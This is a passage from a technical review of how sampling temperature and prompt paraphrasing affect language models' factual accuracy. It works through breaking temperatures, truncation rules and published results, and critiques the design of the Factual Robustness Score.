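| No upper limit | approaches 0.100 | approaches 0.500 |

Both columns start at 0.9, so an answer's probability at temperature 1 does not determine its breaking temperature. For an answer that starts at 0.9 against *K* equally likely rivals, the formula becomes *t* = 1 + ln 9 / ln *K*. The answer breaks at a temperature of 4.2 with two rivals, 2.0 with nine and 1.5 with a hundred.

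### The long tail of unlikely tokens

Most tokens in a model's vocabulary, such as fragments of unrelated words, are not plausible answers. Each has a tiny probability, but there are so many that their combined probability matters. Suppose that 100,000 of them have logits 15 below that of the correct token. At temperature 1, the correct token is about 3.3 million times as probable as any one of them, and together they have only 3% of the probability. The answer breaks at a temperature of 15 / ln 100,000, or about 1.3, where they are together as probable as the correct token. With only nine such tokens, it would break at 15 / ln 9, or about 6.8.

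The tail also makes the correct token's probability fall steeply as temperature rises, from 0.97 at temperature 1 to 0.51 at 1.3, 0.18 at 1.5 and 0.02 at 2.

Real distributions have both plausible wrong answers and a tail. Adding this tail to the toy distribution lowers Bohr's probability at temperature 1 only from 0.90 to 0.88, but it lowers the breaking temperature from 2.0 to 1.27. At temperature 1.27, about 72% of the wrong draws come from the tail, and the rest are the names of other physicists. A break above temperature 1 may therefore be due to the mass of the tail as well as to competing facts, and we cannot tell which from the breaking temperature alone.

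The logits in a real tail vary. *Top-nσ* (2024), which introduces a truncation rule, reports that the logits of the vast majority of tokens follow a bell-shaped distribution. It attributes poor output at high temperatures to the shrinking gap between this "noisy region" and the plausible tokens. A bell-shaped tail takes more probability than a flat one with the same average logit, because the tokens at its upper end gain far more than those at its lower end lose.

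Truncation changes the result because it removes some or all of the tail. In the combined example, keeping only the ten most probable tokens raises the breaking temperature from 1.27 back to 2.0. Top-p truncation protects less if the software applies the temperature first, as common programs for running models (Hugging Face, vLLM and SGLang) do. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) reports that, with that order, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the median number of tokens that top-p keeps from 2 to about 90,000. Under min-p, which keeps every token with at least a fixed fraction of the leading token's probability, the median rises only from 1 to 14.

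Some truncation rules keep the same tokens at every temperature. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the rule in *Min-k Sampling* (2026) selected "Paris" at temperatures of both 1 and 5, while other rules kept noise tokens. The temperature at which an answer becomes wrong is therefore comparable only between tests that truncate in the same way.

### Answers of several tokens

An answer of several tokens has to survive every draw. Four tokens with a probability of 0.84 each give the whole string a probability of 0.50, so the answer is on the point of breaking even though the model strongly favours every part of it. If each token has the same distribution as Bohr in the toy case, with nine equal rivals and no tail, the breaking temperature falls quickly with length:

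| Tokens in the answer | Probability of the string at temperature 1 | Breaking temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.43 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1.14 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.99 |

This exaggerates the effect for most names, because later tokens are often nearly certain once the first has been generated. For example, "Bohr" is much easier to predict after "Niels". Still, a difference in breaking temperature between two facts may come partly from the number of uncertain tokens in their answers.

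Each token of a greedy answer leads its rivals, and the probability of a leading token is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{\sum_j e^{-d_j/t}}$$

where $d_j$ is the gap between its logit and that of token *j*, and is never negative. Raising *t* makes each term in the sum larger or leaves it unchanged, so the probability can only fall or stay the same. The product of several such probabilities behaves in the same way. If a greedy answer's exact string has a probability below one half at some temperature under 1, it must therefore also be below one half at temperature 1.

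An exact string can break below temperature 1 only if its probability at temperature 1 is under one half. A break at 0.6, for example, means that at temperature 1 the model gives more than half of the probability to other strings, though these may be other wordings of the same fact.

### Computing the curve without sampling

A tester can find the breaking temperature for one fixed string without drawing samples. The tester runs the model once on the question followed by the answer and records the logits at each position of the answer. These logits depend only on the preceding text, which is fixed, so they are the same at every temperature. Dividing them by *t*, applying softmax and multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens gives the string's exact probability at any temperature *t*. If the real system truncates the distribution, the calculation must too.

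Sampling is slower and noisier. Fastowski and colleagues draw ten answers at each of ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0, or a hundred answers per question. Tested this way, the toy answer would appear to break at a temperature of 1.8 or lower about 35% of the time, although it actually breaks at 2.0.

A forecasting experiment supports reading an answer distribution from the logits. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, made a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model answer without its usual reasoning. Probabilities computed from the logits matched the frequencies of sampled answers almost exactly (correlation 0.982). They also revealed plausible answers that never appeared in 50 samples.

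The calculation's main limitation is that it covers only one wording of the fact. The curve for that wording is therefore a lower limit on the probability of a correct answer, and the true breaking temperature may be higher. The rule about breaks below temperature 1 also fails for the total over all wordings, because a correct wording that is not the model's top choice can become more probable as the temperature rises.

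The shortcut also fails for a model that reasons before it answers. The model samples its reasoning, which changes with the temperature, so the answer's logits have no fixed text to be computed from.

### Little change between 0 and 1

In most experiments, average accuracy hardly changes between temperatures of 0 and 1. Renze and Guven (2024) ran the best-known early test, reported in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*. They asked nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each multiple-choice question ten times at each temperature. None showed a statistically significant change in accuracy between 0 and 1.

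Three later studies cover newer models and other tasks. *Reliability Under Randomness* (Grover, 2025) compared dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, with sparse ones, which use only some. It used 240 short arithmetic problems and sampled without top-k or top-p truncation. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,200 questions about documents in the prompt. *Blind Men and the Elephant* tested closed-book recall of obscure facts for which sources give two different answers, and counted recall as complete only if the model gave both.

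| Study | Model | Correct or complete at 0 | Correct or complete at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | Mixtral-8x7B (sparse, instruction-tuned) | 30.4% | 30.3% |
| Grover | Qwen2.5-3B (dense, instruction-tuned) | 11.7% | 12.1% |
| Grover | OLMoE-7B (sparse, base) | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Tighidet and colleagues | OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 69.7% | 68.8% |
| Tighidet and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B | 91.7% | 91.0% |
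| *Blind Men and the Elephant* | GPT-OSS-120B | 22.5% | 22.7% |
| *Blind Men and the Elephant* | Gemma-4-31B | 11.3% | 11.8% |

Only OLMoE lost a large share of its accuracy. Grover concludes that instruction tuning, rather than sparsity, determines how well a model withstands temperature. The comparison supports this only weakly, because it includes only one base model and no dense one, and OLMoE's decline was about five problems out of 240. Answer length may also have contributed. The prompt asked for only a number. Qwen always complied, but OLMoE almost always added text, which gave sampling more chances to go wrong.

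In MemoReason, the model can usually find or work out the answer from the document, so a stable result there is not evidence of stable memory. The recall test does depend on memory, but the usual settings for its Qwen and Gemma models include both top-k and top-p truncation, which removes the tail. GPT-OSS-120B ran with top-p at 1.0, which removes nothing, and its results changed just as little. This is consistent with the calculation that the tail holds only a few per cent of the probability at temperature 1.

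### Averages that hide individual changes

Average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers become less stable. For example, a model might choose between one correct and one wrong answer on each of two questions, giving the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on the first and 0.1 on the second at temperature 1. At temperature 2, these probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. Average accuracy is still 50%, but the probability of the more likely answer has fallen from 0.9 to 0.75 on both questions.

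Renze and Guven found that on two of their ten problem sets, a law-school logic test and SAT mathematics, accuracy on individual problems varied significantly with temperature while average accuracy stayed about the same.

Sarfati and colleagues found a much larger gap between accuracy and agreement. They tested an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model on 296 questions about real events, most of which came with news articles. With the prompt fixed, they drew ten answers per question at each of ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. Accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of 37% up to a temperature of 1.6, then fell to 33% at 2.0. Self-consistency fell throughout, from 66% at 0.2 to 30% at 2.0, and the average number of different answers per question rose from 1.86 to 3.50.

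Accuracy barely changed up to a temperature of 1.6, but agreement fell, so the model must have been losing correct answers on some questions and gaining them on others, as well as swapping one wrong answer for another. Accuracy dropped at higher temperatures mostly because some of the output was unusable. At 2.0, the program could extract an answer from only 92% of the responses. If the other 8% would have been right as often as the rest, they account for about three of the four percentage points lost.

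### Collapse above 1

Renze and Guven ran one model, GPT-3.5, at higher temperatures. Its accuracy fell rapidly above 1.0 and reached zero at about 1.6. Random guessing among four or five options would have scored at least 20%, so the model's text had become too incoherent to contain usable answers.

La Rosa tested 13 open-weight models for this kind of failure at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. The models answered ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro after written reasoning. Without truncation, six models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points of accuracy from 0.7 to 1.3, and the other seven lost at most 10. In the six fragile models, the share of responses that ran to the length limit or contained no readable answer rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share of wrong answers stayed level or fell. Most of the lost accuracy therefore did not come from models choosing a competing answer.

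Truncation recovered nearly all of the accuracy lost at high temperature. On every fragile model for which La Rosa compared truncation rules, the best rule brought accuracy at temperature 1.3 back to within six points of its level at 0.7, as we would expect if sampling tokens from the tail of the distribution caused the collapse.

Longer responses are more likely to include a stray token drawn from the tail of the distribution. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being one, a five-token answer avoids them 99.5% of the time, but a 398-token answer does so only 67% of the time. Typical responses were 398 tokens long on MMLU-Pro and 212 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On GSM8K, two models lost 30 and 38 points, and none of the others lost more than 12. Models can recover from some stray tokens, and the two tasks differ in other ways, so length probably explains only part of the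 difference in losses.

The effect of temperature also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B lost 38 points on MMLU-Pro, but Hermes-3, which has the same base model but different post-training, lost 19. Qwen3-8B, from which the 8-billion-parameter forecasting model was made, was among the seven robust models. That may help to explain why the forecaster stayed accurate at temperatures where GPT-3.5 produced nonsense. La Rosa's figures for single models are imprecise because each task had only 50 questions, but the division between robust and fragile models is clear.

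### Is the change a phase transition?

Some physicists describe the onset of nonsense as a phase transition, a sharp change in a system's overall behaviour at a critical temperature, as when a heated magnet loses its magnetism. In *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024) sampled long texts without truncation from small base models (160 million to 2.8 billion parameters). They replaced each word with its part of speech and measured how strongly distant positions were related.

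Below a temperature of about 1, the texts fell into repetition, so the relation persisted at any distance. Above it, the texts were incomprehensible and the relation disappeared over a short distance. Near 1, the relation weakened slowly with distance, as it does in human writing. One measure of these relations kept growing with the length of the text below the critical temperature but levelled off above it, which is the evidence for a true transition.

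Other work suggests that the critical temperature is not universal. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the effect of temperature depends strongly on the prompt. Many prompts have a transition near a temperature of 1, one far below it, or both. One observed change is better described as a gradual crossover. *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025), by contrast, found that Qwen2.5 models of different sizes all began to produce nonsense at the same temperature.

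None of these studies tested factual answers, and their results do not transfer directly to short answers. Strictly speaking, a phase transition occurs only in the limit of infinitely long text. The probability of a five-token answer changes smoothly with temperature, although the tail of unlikely tokens can make it fall steeply. But if a family of models starts to produce nonsense at a particular temperature, a correct answer that turns wrong near that temperature may reflect the family more than the fact being tested.

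### Why short factual answers decline steadily

Fastowski and colleagues found that accuracy fell steadily as they raised the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, and presented this as contradicting Renze and Guven. They describe the earlier result as covering temperatures up to 1.6, but Renze and Guven claim stable accuracy only up to 1.0 and report a collapse above that. The two studies therefore agree over most of the upper half of the range.

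At temperatures below 1, the choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Fastowski and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly at temperature 0, so no wrong answers could become correct and offset the losses. In the example of two questions with one rival each, they would have kept only the question whose correct answer had a probability of 0.9, and accuracy would have fallen from 90% to 75%. Renze and Guven kept both correctly and incorrectly answered questions.

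Selection cannot be the only reason, because Cacioli did not select questions in this way and still found that accuracy on short trivia answers fell as the temperature rose. The form of the answer also matters. In a four-option test, a model that keeps to the options would still be right about a quarter of the time even if its distribution were completely flat. An open question has one correct answer, in a few wordings, and a vast number of wrong ones, so raising the temperature turns far more correct answers into wrong ones than the reverse.

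## How does the Factual Robustness Score work, and what do its numbers show?

The Factual Robustness Score (FRS) rates each fact that a model answers correctly at temperature 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is higher when the answer stays correct at higher temperatures, and lower when its tokens have higher entropy. Fastowski and colleagues published the score in November 2025 in the Findings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing. The five models they tested averaged from 0.76 to just over 0.93. These averages mostly reflect how many of a model's answers stayed correct at every temperature tested, because each such answer gets a perfect score.

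### The test

Fastowski and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, LLaMA-3.2-3B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-14B, all from 2024. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o-mini. The questions came from SQuAD, a reading test on Wikipedia passages; TriviaQA; and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The researchers left out the accompanying passages to make the test closed-book.

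Each prompt began with two example questions and short answers, to discourage full sentences, and generation stopped after five tokens. The models first answered at temperature 0, and the researchers kept only questions where the answer matched the reference answer exactly. They collected 1,000 such questions for each model on each question set.

They then computed the mean token entropy of each correct answer, using the ten most probable candidates at each token position. The paper calls this the entropy at temperature 0, but the values presumably come from the model's unscaled probabilities, because a temperature near 0 would put nearly all the probability on one token and make almost every entropy 0.

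Finally, each model answered each of its questions ten times at each of the ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0, for 1.5 million samples across the whole study. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. The breaking temperature, $t_b$, is the lowest temperature at which fewer than five of the ten answers were correct.

### The formula

The score starts from a quantity *f*, which combines the average entropy *H* with the breaking temperature:

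$$f = (1-H)^d\,(t_b+1) - \frac{H}{t_b+1}$$

The first term raises the score most when the model is certain of its answer and the answer also withstands high temperatures. It multiplies $(t_b+1)$ by $(1-H)$, which is 1 when the model puts all its probability on one candidate and 0 when ten candidates are equally likely.

The second term penalizes entropy. Fastowski and colleagues argue that a model with very high entropy is "essentially guessing", even if its answer happens to withstand high temperatures. The penalty is small for most answers and shrinks further as the breaking temperature rises.

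The exponent *d* sets how sharply the reward falls as entropy rises. When *d* = 1, the decline is linear. The paper suggests higher values for uses such as medicine, where even moderate uncertainty is a concern, and lower values for general tasks.

Since *f* can be as low as −1 and has no upper limit, a second formula converts it to a score between 0 and 1:

$$FRS = \frac{f+1}{f+2}$$

The paper's appendix derives this as min–max normalisation, which rescales a quantity by its smallest and largest values. That method needs a finite maximum, and *f* has none. The formula is better understood as a curve that rises quickly at first and then flattens as it approaches 1. At *d* = 1, it gives these scores:

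| Average entropy | Breaks at 0.6 | Breaks at 1.0 | Breaks at 1.4 | Breaks at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 0.237 (toy answer) | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

Some of these combinations, such as an entropy of 0 with a break at 0.6, would not occur in practice, but they show how narrow the range is. An answer that breaks at a temperature of 2.0 or lower can score at most 0.80. To reach 0.9, an answer with zero entropy would have to break at a temperature of 7.

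The study tested temperatures only up to 2.0, so it has no breaking temperature for answers that were still correct at 2.0. It gives them all a score of 1, which the formula approaches only as the breaking temperature goes to infinity. As a result, no answer can score between 0.80 and 1.

### Scoring one answer

The toy answer, in which "Bohr" has a probability of 0.9 and nine rivals share the rest, has an entropy of 0.237. If the test records it as breaking at 2.0, then at *d* = 1

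$$f = 0.763 \times 3 - \frac{0.237}{3} = 2.21, \qquad FRS = \frac{3.21}{4.21} = 0.76$$

Raising *d* to 10 lowers the score to 0.53, and raising it to 50 lowers it to 0.48.

At a temperature of 2.0, the toy answer is correct exactly half the time. In 38% of tests, fewer than five of the ten samples are correct, so the answer fails. In the other 62%, it passes, and it scores 1 if it also passed at every lower temperature.

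Over the whole procedure, about 35% of tests would record a break too early, at a temperature of 1.8 or below, about 24% would record one at 2.0, and about 40% would record none. The exact temperature of a recorded break hardly affects the score, which would nearly always be between 0.73 and 0.76, but whether the test records a break at all changes the score by about a quarter. Averages over thousands of questions smooth out this noise, but the score of a single fact near the limit is unreliable.

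### The published results

The steady fall in accuracy was steepest for the two LLaMA models, which lost more than 60% of their accuracy in some cases. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B lost less.

Accuracy falls much less on unselected questions at ordinary temperatures. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) reports accuracy for almost greedy decoding and for a temperature of 1. Between these settings, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 45% to 40% on TriviaQA and from 38% to 36% on HotpotQA, while Qwen3-8B fell from 58% to 53% on TriviaQA and from 58% to 56% on HotpotQA. These figures may understate how many correct answers were lost, since some wrong answers may have become right, but they suggest that much of the decline in the FRS experiments happened above a temperature of 1.

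The same study shows that results can depend heavily on the task. On MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, both models' accuracy fell to between 12% and 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Forgotten facts alone would not push a model below chance, so many of the answers were probably unusable.

Fastowski and colleagues report these average scores over the three question sets:

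| Model | *d* = 1 | *d* = 2 | *d* = 5 | *d* = 10 | *d* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.761 | 0.727 | 0.669 | 0.629 | 0.587 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.812 | 0.787 | 0.741 | 0.706 | 0.663 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.855 | 0.836 | 0.799 | 0.771 | 0.740 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.923 | 0.919 | 0.910 | 0.900 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.913 | 0.898 | 0.878 |

Within each family the larger model scored higher, but Qwen2.5-3B beat LLaMA-3.1-8B, which is more than twice its size. The paper concludes that size alone does not predict robustness across families and that architecture and training must matter too. The comparison supports the claim about size, but it can't show which difference between the families is responsible, since they differ in training data, post-training and vocabulary.

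The paper's abstract says that robustness "varies significantly", but the caption of its main table says the difference between larger and smaller models is not significant. The paper reports no statistical test. With 3,000 answers per model, chance variation in the choice of questions should change a model's average by only a few thousandths, so it can't explain the gap between 0.761 and 0.935. The order of the top two models is less certain, because GPT-4o-mini is slightly ahead at *d* = 10 and slightly behind at the other values.

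### How many answers never broke

At least 67.5% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers were still passing at a temperature of 2.0. This follows from the model's average score of 0.935, because unbroken answers score 1 and broken answers score at most 0.80. If a share *u* of the answers are unbroken, the average is at most *u* + 0.80(1 − *u*), so an average of 0.935 requires *u* to be at least 0.675.

The column for *d* = 50 allows a rough estimate of the share itself. At that setting, the reward nearly vanishes for any answer with an entropy above about 0.1, and a broken answer scores a little under 0.5. Broken answers with almost no entropy score more, up to 0.80. Unbroken answers still score 1, because the paper assigns them that score whatever the value of *d*. If broken answers averaged 0.5 for every model, the shares would be as follows (these are calculations from the published averages, not figures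 from the paper):

| Model | Minimum share unbroken | Estimated share unbroken | Implied average of broken answers at *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0% | 17% | 0.71 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6% | 33% | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.5% | 48% | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.5% | 75% | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.5% | 76% | 0.73 |

The estimates are approximate. If broken answers averaged between 0.45 and 0.55 at *d* = 50, the unbroken share would range from 8% to 25% for LLaMA-3.2-3B and from 73% to 78% for Qwen2.5-14B. Even so, broken answers score about 0.7 whichever model they come from, and the averages differ mainly because some models have many more unbroken answers.

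Reporting that share directly would be simpler. "About three-quarters of this model's correct answers were still right at least half the time at temperature 2.0" is easier to interpret than an average FRS of 0.935, and it doesn't depend on the arbitrary value of 1.

That value also widens the gap between models. If the paper had instead treated each unbroken answer as breaking at 2.2, the next step on its scale, the highest possible score would be 0.81. By the estimates above, the gap between the best and worst models would shrink from 0.17 to about 0.06. Neither choice is correct, since the true breaking temperatures are unknown. Fastowski and colleagues acknowledge the empty range between 0.8 and 1 and suggest filling it by testing higher temperatures.

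The unbroken share also affects how far a model's score falls as *d* rises. The LLaMA models' scores fell the most, by 0.174 for the smaller model and 0.149 for the larger, which the paper attributes to greater initial uncertainty. However, only broken answers can score lower as *d* rises, so a model with more of them will fall further even if their entropies are no higher than those of another model's broken answers.

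### Two measures of one distribution

The score combines entropy with breaking temperature on the grounds that they capture different aspects of robustness. The paper supports this with their correlation, which averaged about −0.48 for most models and −0.24 for GPT-4o-mini. (A correlation of −1 would be a perfect inverse linear relationship, and 0 would be no linear relationship.) Answers with higher entropy tended to break at lower temperatures, but entropy alone did not determine the breaking temperature.

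But both numbers come from the same logits. For an answer of one token with probability *p*, differentiating the softmax formula gives the rate at which the answer loses probability as temperature rises:

$$\frac{d \ln p}{dt} = -\frac{H_t + \ln p}{t}$$

Here $H_t$ is the entropy over all the candidates at temperature *t*, calculated with natural logarithms. For the toy answer at a temperature of 1, the entropy is 0.545 and ln *p* is −0.105, so ln *p* falls at a rate of 0.44 per unit of temperature. If two answers have the same probability, the one with the higher entropy loses it faster as the temperature starts to rise.

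Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that raising the temperature of a classifier, which assigns probabilities to a fixed set of options, increases its entropy. The same reasoning applies to a model choosing one token, but not automatically to a whole generated text. The entropy in the FRS is one point on the curve of entropy against temperature, and the breaking temperature is where a related curve crosses one half.

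A correlation well short of −1 doesn't show that the two are separate properties. Each breaking temperature is noisy because only ten samples were taken at each temperature, and noise weakens correlations. The cut-off at 2.0 also hides differences among answers that have not broken by then, which are probably about three-quarters of GPT-4o-mini's. The paper does not explain whether the correlation includes these answers, or what value they were given. The relation is also curved, but the correlation used measures only how well a straight line fits.

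Still, breaking temperature can add information, because answers with the same entropy can break at very different temperatures. Suppose a model gives "Bohr" a probability of 0.765 and "Rutherford" the remaining 0.235. The entropy is again 0.237, but with only one rival, Bohr's probability never falls below one half, however high the temperature. With exact measurement, this answer never breaks and scores 1, while the toy answer with nine rivals scores 0.76.

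At a temperature of 1, the answer with a perfect score is wrong 23.5% of the time, while the answer with the lower score is wrong 10% of the time. The FRS ranks the first answer higher because it is right 64% of the time at a temperature of 2.0, compared with 50% for the second. Someone who runs a model at ordinary settings would prefer the answer with the lower score.

Including entropy in the formula does not resolve this conflict, because the two entropies are equal. Different entropies would not have helped either, since an unbroken answer scores 1 regardless of its entropy. Entropy therefore does not affect the score for most answers from the two strongest models, even though it is one of the two quantities the score was designed to combine.

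Combining the two parts is useful only if the combined score predicts something better than either part alone, such as errors in new samples or after a change of wording. The paper compares models and types of question by their scores, but does not test whether the score predicts any such outcome.

### Each model has its own questions

Fastowski and colleagues score each model on a different set of 1,000 questions that it answered correctly, which makes the models' average scores hard to compare. A small model's set may cover mostly famous facts, while a larger model's set may also include obscure facts on which it is less robust. The larger model's average could then be lower because it can answer a wider range of questions. Its average could also be higher, if it is more robust on obscure facts than the small model is on famous ones. Scoring all five models only on questions that they all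 answered correctly would remove this difficulty.

The selection also removes every wrong answer. The paper describes this as filtering out confident errors to simulate a well-calibrated model, so that miscalibration does not confound the effect of temperature. This is reasonable for studying temperature, but it means that a model that knows a fifth of the facts in a question set can have the same FRS as one that knows four-fifths, if their correct answers are equally stable. The score therefore needs to be reported alongside accuracy.

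Post-training can also change a score by sharpening the model's distributions. If all of a model's logits were 10% larger, the toy answer would break at a temperature of 2.2 instead of 2.0, and its score would rise from 0.76 to 1.

### Numbers and names

To find out which facts are most robust, Fastowski and colleagues took each model's 1,000 highest-scoring and 1,000 lowest-scoring answers. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on 5,500 labelled questions to sort questions by the kind of answer required. It sorted 96.6% of a separate 500 correctly. They compared numbers, places, people, and a mixed group that included languages and colours.

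For LLaMA-3.2-3B, 64.8% of the number questions were in the top group and the rest were in the bottom one. If the type of question made no difference, about 50% would be in the top group. The highest share in the top group for any model was 72.9% for numbers and 64.9% for places. Answers that name a person or group were the least robust for every model, and the larger models did worse on them than LLaMA-3.2-3B.

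The paper's explanation is that numbers usually take fewer tokens than names, so they have fewer chances to go wrong. This fits the finding that breaking temperature falls as the count of uncertain tokens rises. The team did not test this by comparing numbers and names of equal length, so it remains a hypothesis.

The marking may also reject correct answers that are names. A sampled answer counts as correct only if it contains the whole reference answer. For the atom question in the paper's examples, the reference is "Niels Bohr", so the answer "Bohr" fails. A model that begins "The Danish physicist" may reach the five-token limit before it gives the name. A year such as 1931 can be written in fewer ways, so the marking is less likely to miss a correct answer. Higher temperatures produce more varied wording, so some of the apparent fragility of names could come from changes in phrasing rather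 than wrong answers.

The groups for the strongest models also have a problem. At least 67.5% of Qwen2.5-14B's 3,000 answers are tied at a score of 1. That is more than 2,000 answers for 1,000 places in the top group, and the paper does not explain how the 1,000 were chosen. At most about 975 of the model's answers broke, so the bottom group of 1,000 must also include some with perfect scores, more than 200 by the estimate above. The result for numbers and names is more informative for the LLaMA models, where most answers broke and the scores vary more.

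### Truncation settings

The paper gives the sampling temperatures but not the top-k or top-p settings. Its explanation of entropy mentions restricting "the top token choices to 10", but it is unclear whether this restriction also applied when the models generated answers.

If the team set only the temperature, the open-weight models may have run with the defaults of the software and of each model's own settings file. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, which describes the standard library for running such models, top-k defaults to 50. Settings files can change this, and they seem to differ between the two families:

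- For Qwen, the *generation config* of a model that appears to derive from the family sets top-k to 20 and top-p to 0.8. It also sets a repetition penalty, which lowers the logits of tokens already in the text. The usage example that Qwen gives for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has the same top-p and penalty.
- For Llama, the *generation config* of a model derived from Llama-3.1-8B sets top-p to 0.9 and does not set top-k. Together AI's *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?* (2025) gives the same top-p for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

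None of these is the file of a model in the study, but they indicate what the defaults may have been. Qwen's are stricter and would protect its answers more at high temperatures. The toy answer with nine rivals and a long tail of 100,000 unlikely tokens shows the size of the effect at a temperature of 2.0, leaving out the repetition penalty:

| Truncation, after temperature | Correct at 2.0 | Chance of failing the test at 2.0 |
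|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | Almost 100% |
| Top-k 50 and top-p 0.9 (as for Llama) | 53% | 31% |
| Top-k 20 and top-p 0.8 (as for Qwen) | 60% | 17% |

The logits are identical in all three rows. This answer has a chance of staying correct only with some form of truncation, and the stricter defaults nearly halve its risk of failing at temperature 2.0.

The paper does not give enough information to determine which settings applied. They could be checked in the team's released code and the settings files for the exact model versions. Until someone does that, a difference in truncation could explain part of the gap between Qwen and LLaMA.

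Differences in sampling settings are unlikely to be the only reason the two families differ. La Rosa tested both in the same software with no truncation, using a similar rule for whole sets of questions. Under this rule, a model has collapsed when its accuracy is less than half its accuracy at temperature 0.7. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 1.5 on school mathematics and at 1.3 on the harder multiple-choice test, while Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at 1.7 and 1.5. The two families rank in the same order in the FRS results. With one truncation rule, top-nσ, neither model collapsed on either task at temperatures up to 2.0, so truncation can matter more than the difference between the families.

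Without truncation, Qwen2.5-7B solved only 2% of the mathematics problems at temperature 2.0, whereas most of Qwen2.5-14B's short answers in the FRS study still passed. This difference could be due to truncation or to the much greater length of the mathematics solutions.

### Cost and scope

Fastowski and colleagues say a key limitation is the computation needed to find the breaking temperature, and propose binary search to reduce it. The tester tries a temperature near the middle of the range, moves up if the answer passes and down if it fails, and repeats. With ten temperatures, this requires at most four tests, or 40 samples per question instead of 100.

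Binary search relies on the success rate falling steadily as temperature rises. The probability of a greedy answer's exact string does fall this way, but a success rate estimated from ten noisy samples may not, and one unlucky result near the middle can send the search to the wrong half. However, binary search gives a sound answer at most four chances to fail by accident, compared with ten in a full sweep. The two procedures can give slightly different averages, so a study should not mix them. If a model's logits are available, computing the curve for a fixed answer avoids this sampling noise.

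The paper also lists as limitations that it tested no temperatures above 2.0 or between its steps, and that it used only closed-book questions. Systems that retrieve documents may behave differently. The paper suggests using low scores to choose facts for further training, but does not try this.

In a later study of truncation, La Rosa cites the paper for the link between entropy and sensitivity to temperature, but measures accuracy and unusable output instead of computing the FRS. These measures can distinguish a model that switches to a wrong answer from one that stops producing readable text, while the FRS records both as a break.

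## How do evaluations that vary the prompt measure robustness?

Fastowski and colleagues asked each question a hundred times in the same words. Many other researchers instead word each question in several ways, usually ask the model each version once with greedy decoding, and check whether the answer changes.

Researchers were testing models with reworded prompts before today's chat models existed. Gan and Ng found in 2019 that models' accuracy on SQuAD fell substantially when the questions were paraphrased. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, showed that models often answered paraphrases of the same factual query inconsistently. Mahaut and colleagues (2024), in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, found that a model's confidence in a fact also often changed when they reworded the fact.

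### Building the test

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions. For factual questions, their procedure had five steps:

1. GPT-4.1-mini writes several rewordings of each question.
2. A filter drops any rewording that shares 80% or more of its words with the original.
3. GPT-4.1-mini judges whether each remaining version asks for exactly the same information, and a smaller model checks that each version entails the other.
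4. The model under test answers every version with greedy decoding.
5. A grader marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

To test the third step, human annotators checked about 1,250 pairs of questions, with 92% to 98% agreement depending on the question set.

Greedy decoding separates the effect of wording from that of chance, because sampled answers can differ even when the wording makes no difference.

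Other researchers keep the question the same and change the text around it: the instructions, the order of the example questions, the order of the options in a multiple-choice test, or a stray word at the end. These changes are less likely to alter the question's meaning, but they are less like the way people reword a question.

### Scoring agreement

The simplest measure is the average accuracy for each form of the prompt, along with how much that accuracy varies across forms. As with temperature, average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, so testers also need a score for each question.

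One way to measure robustness is to count how many questions a model answers correctly in every wording, and how many in at least one. In *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B reworded simple factual questions up to eight times each and then answered them. It answered 40.8% of the questions correctly in at least one wording, but only 10.8% in all of them. Extra wordings can raise the first figure and lower the second, because each one is another chance for a lucky guess or a mistake.

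*Rethinking Hallucinations*, by Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, defines two measures that compare the answers with each other instead of with the truth. Ambiguity is the share of questions on which any two forms of the prompt produce different answers:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \max_{i,j} \mathbb{1}\left[G(p^i(x_k)) \neq G(p^j(x_k))\right]$$

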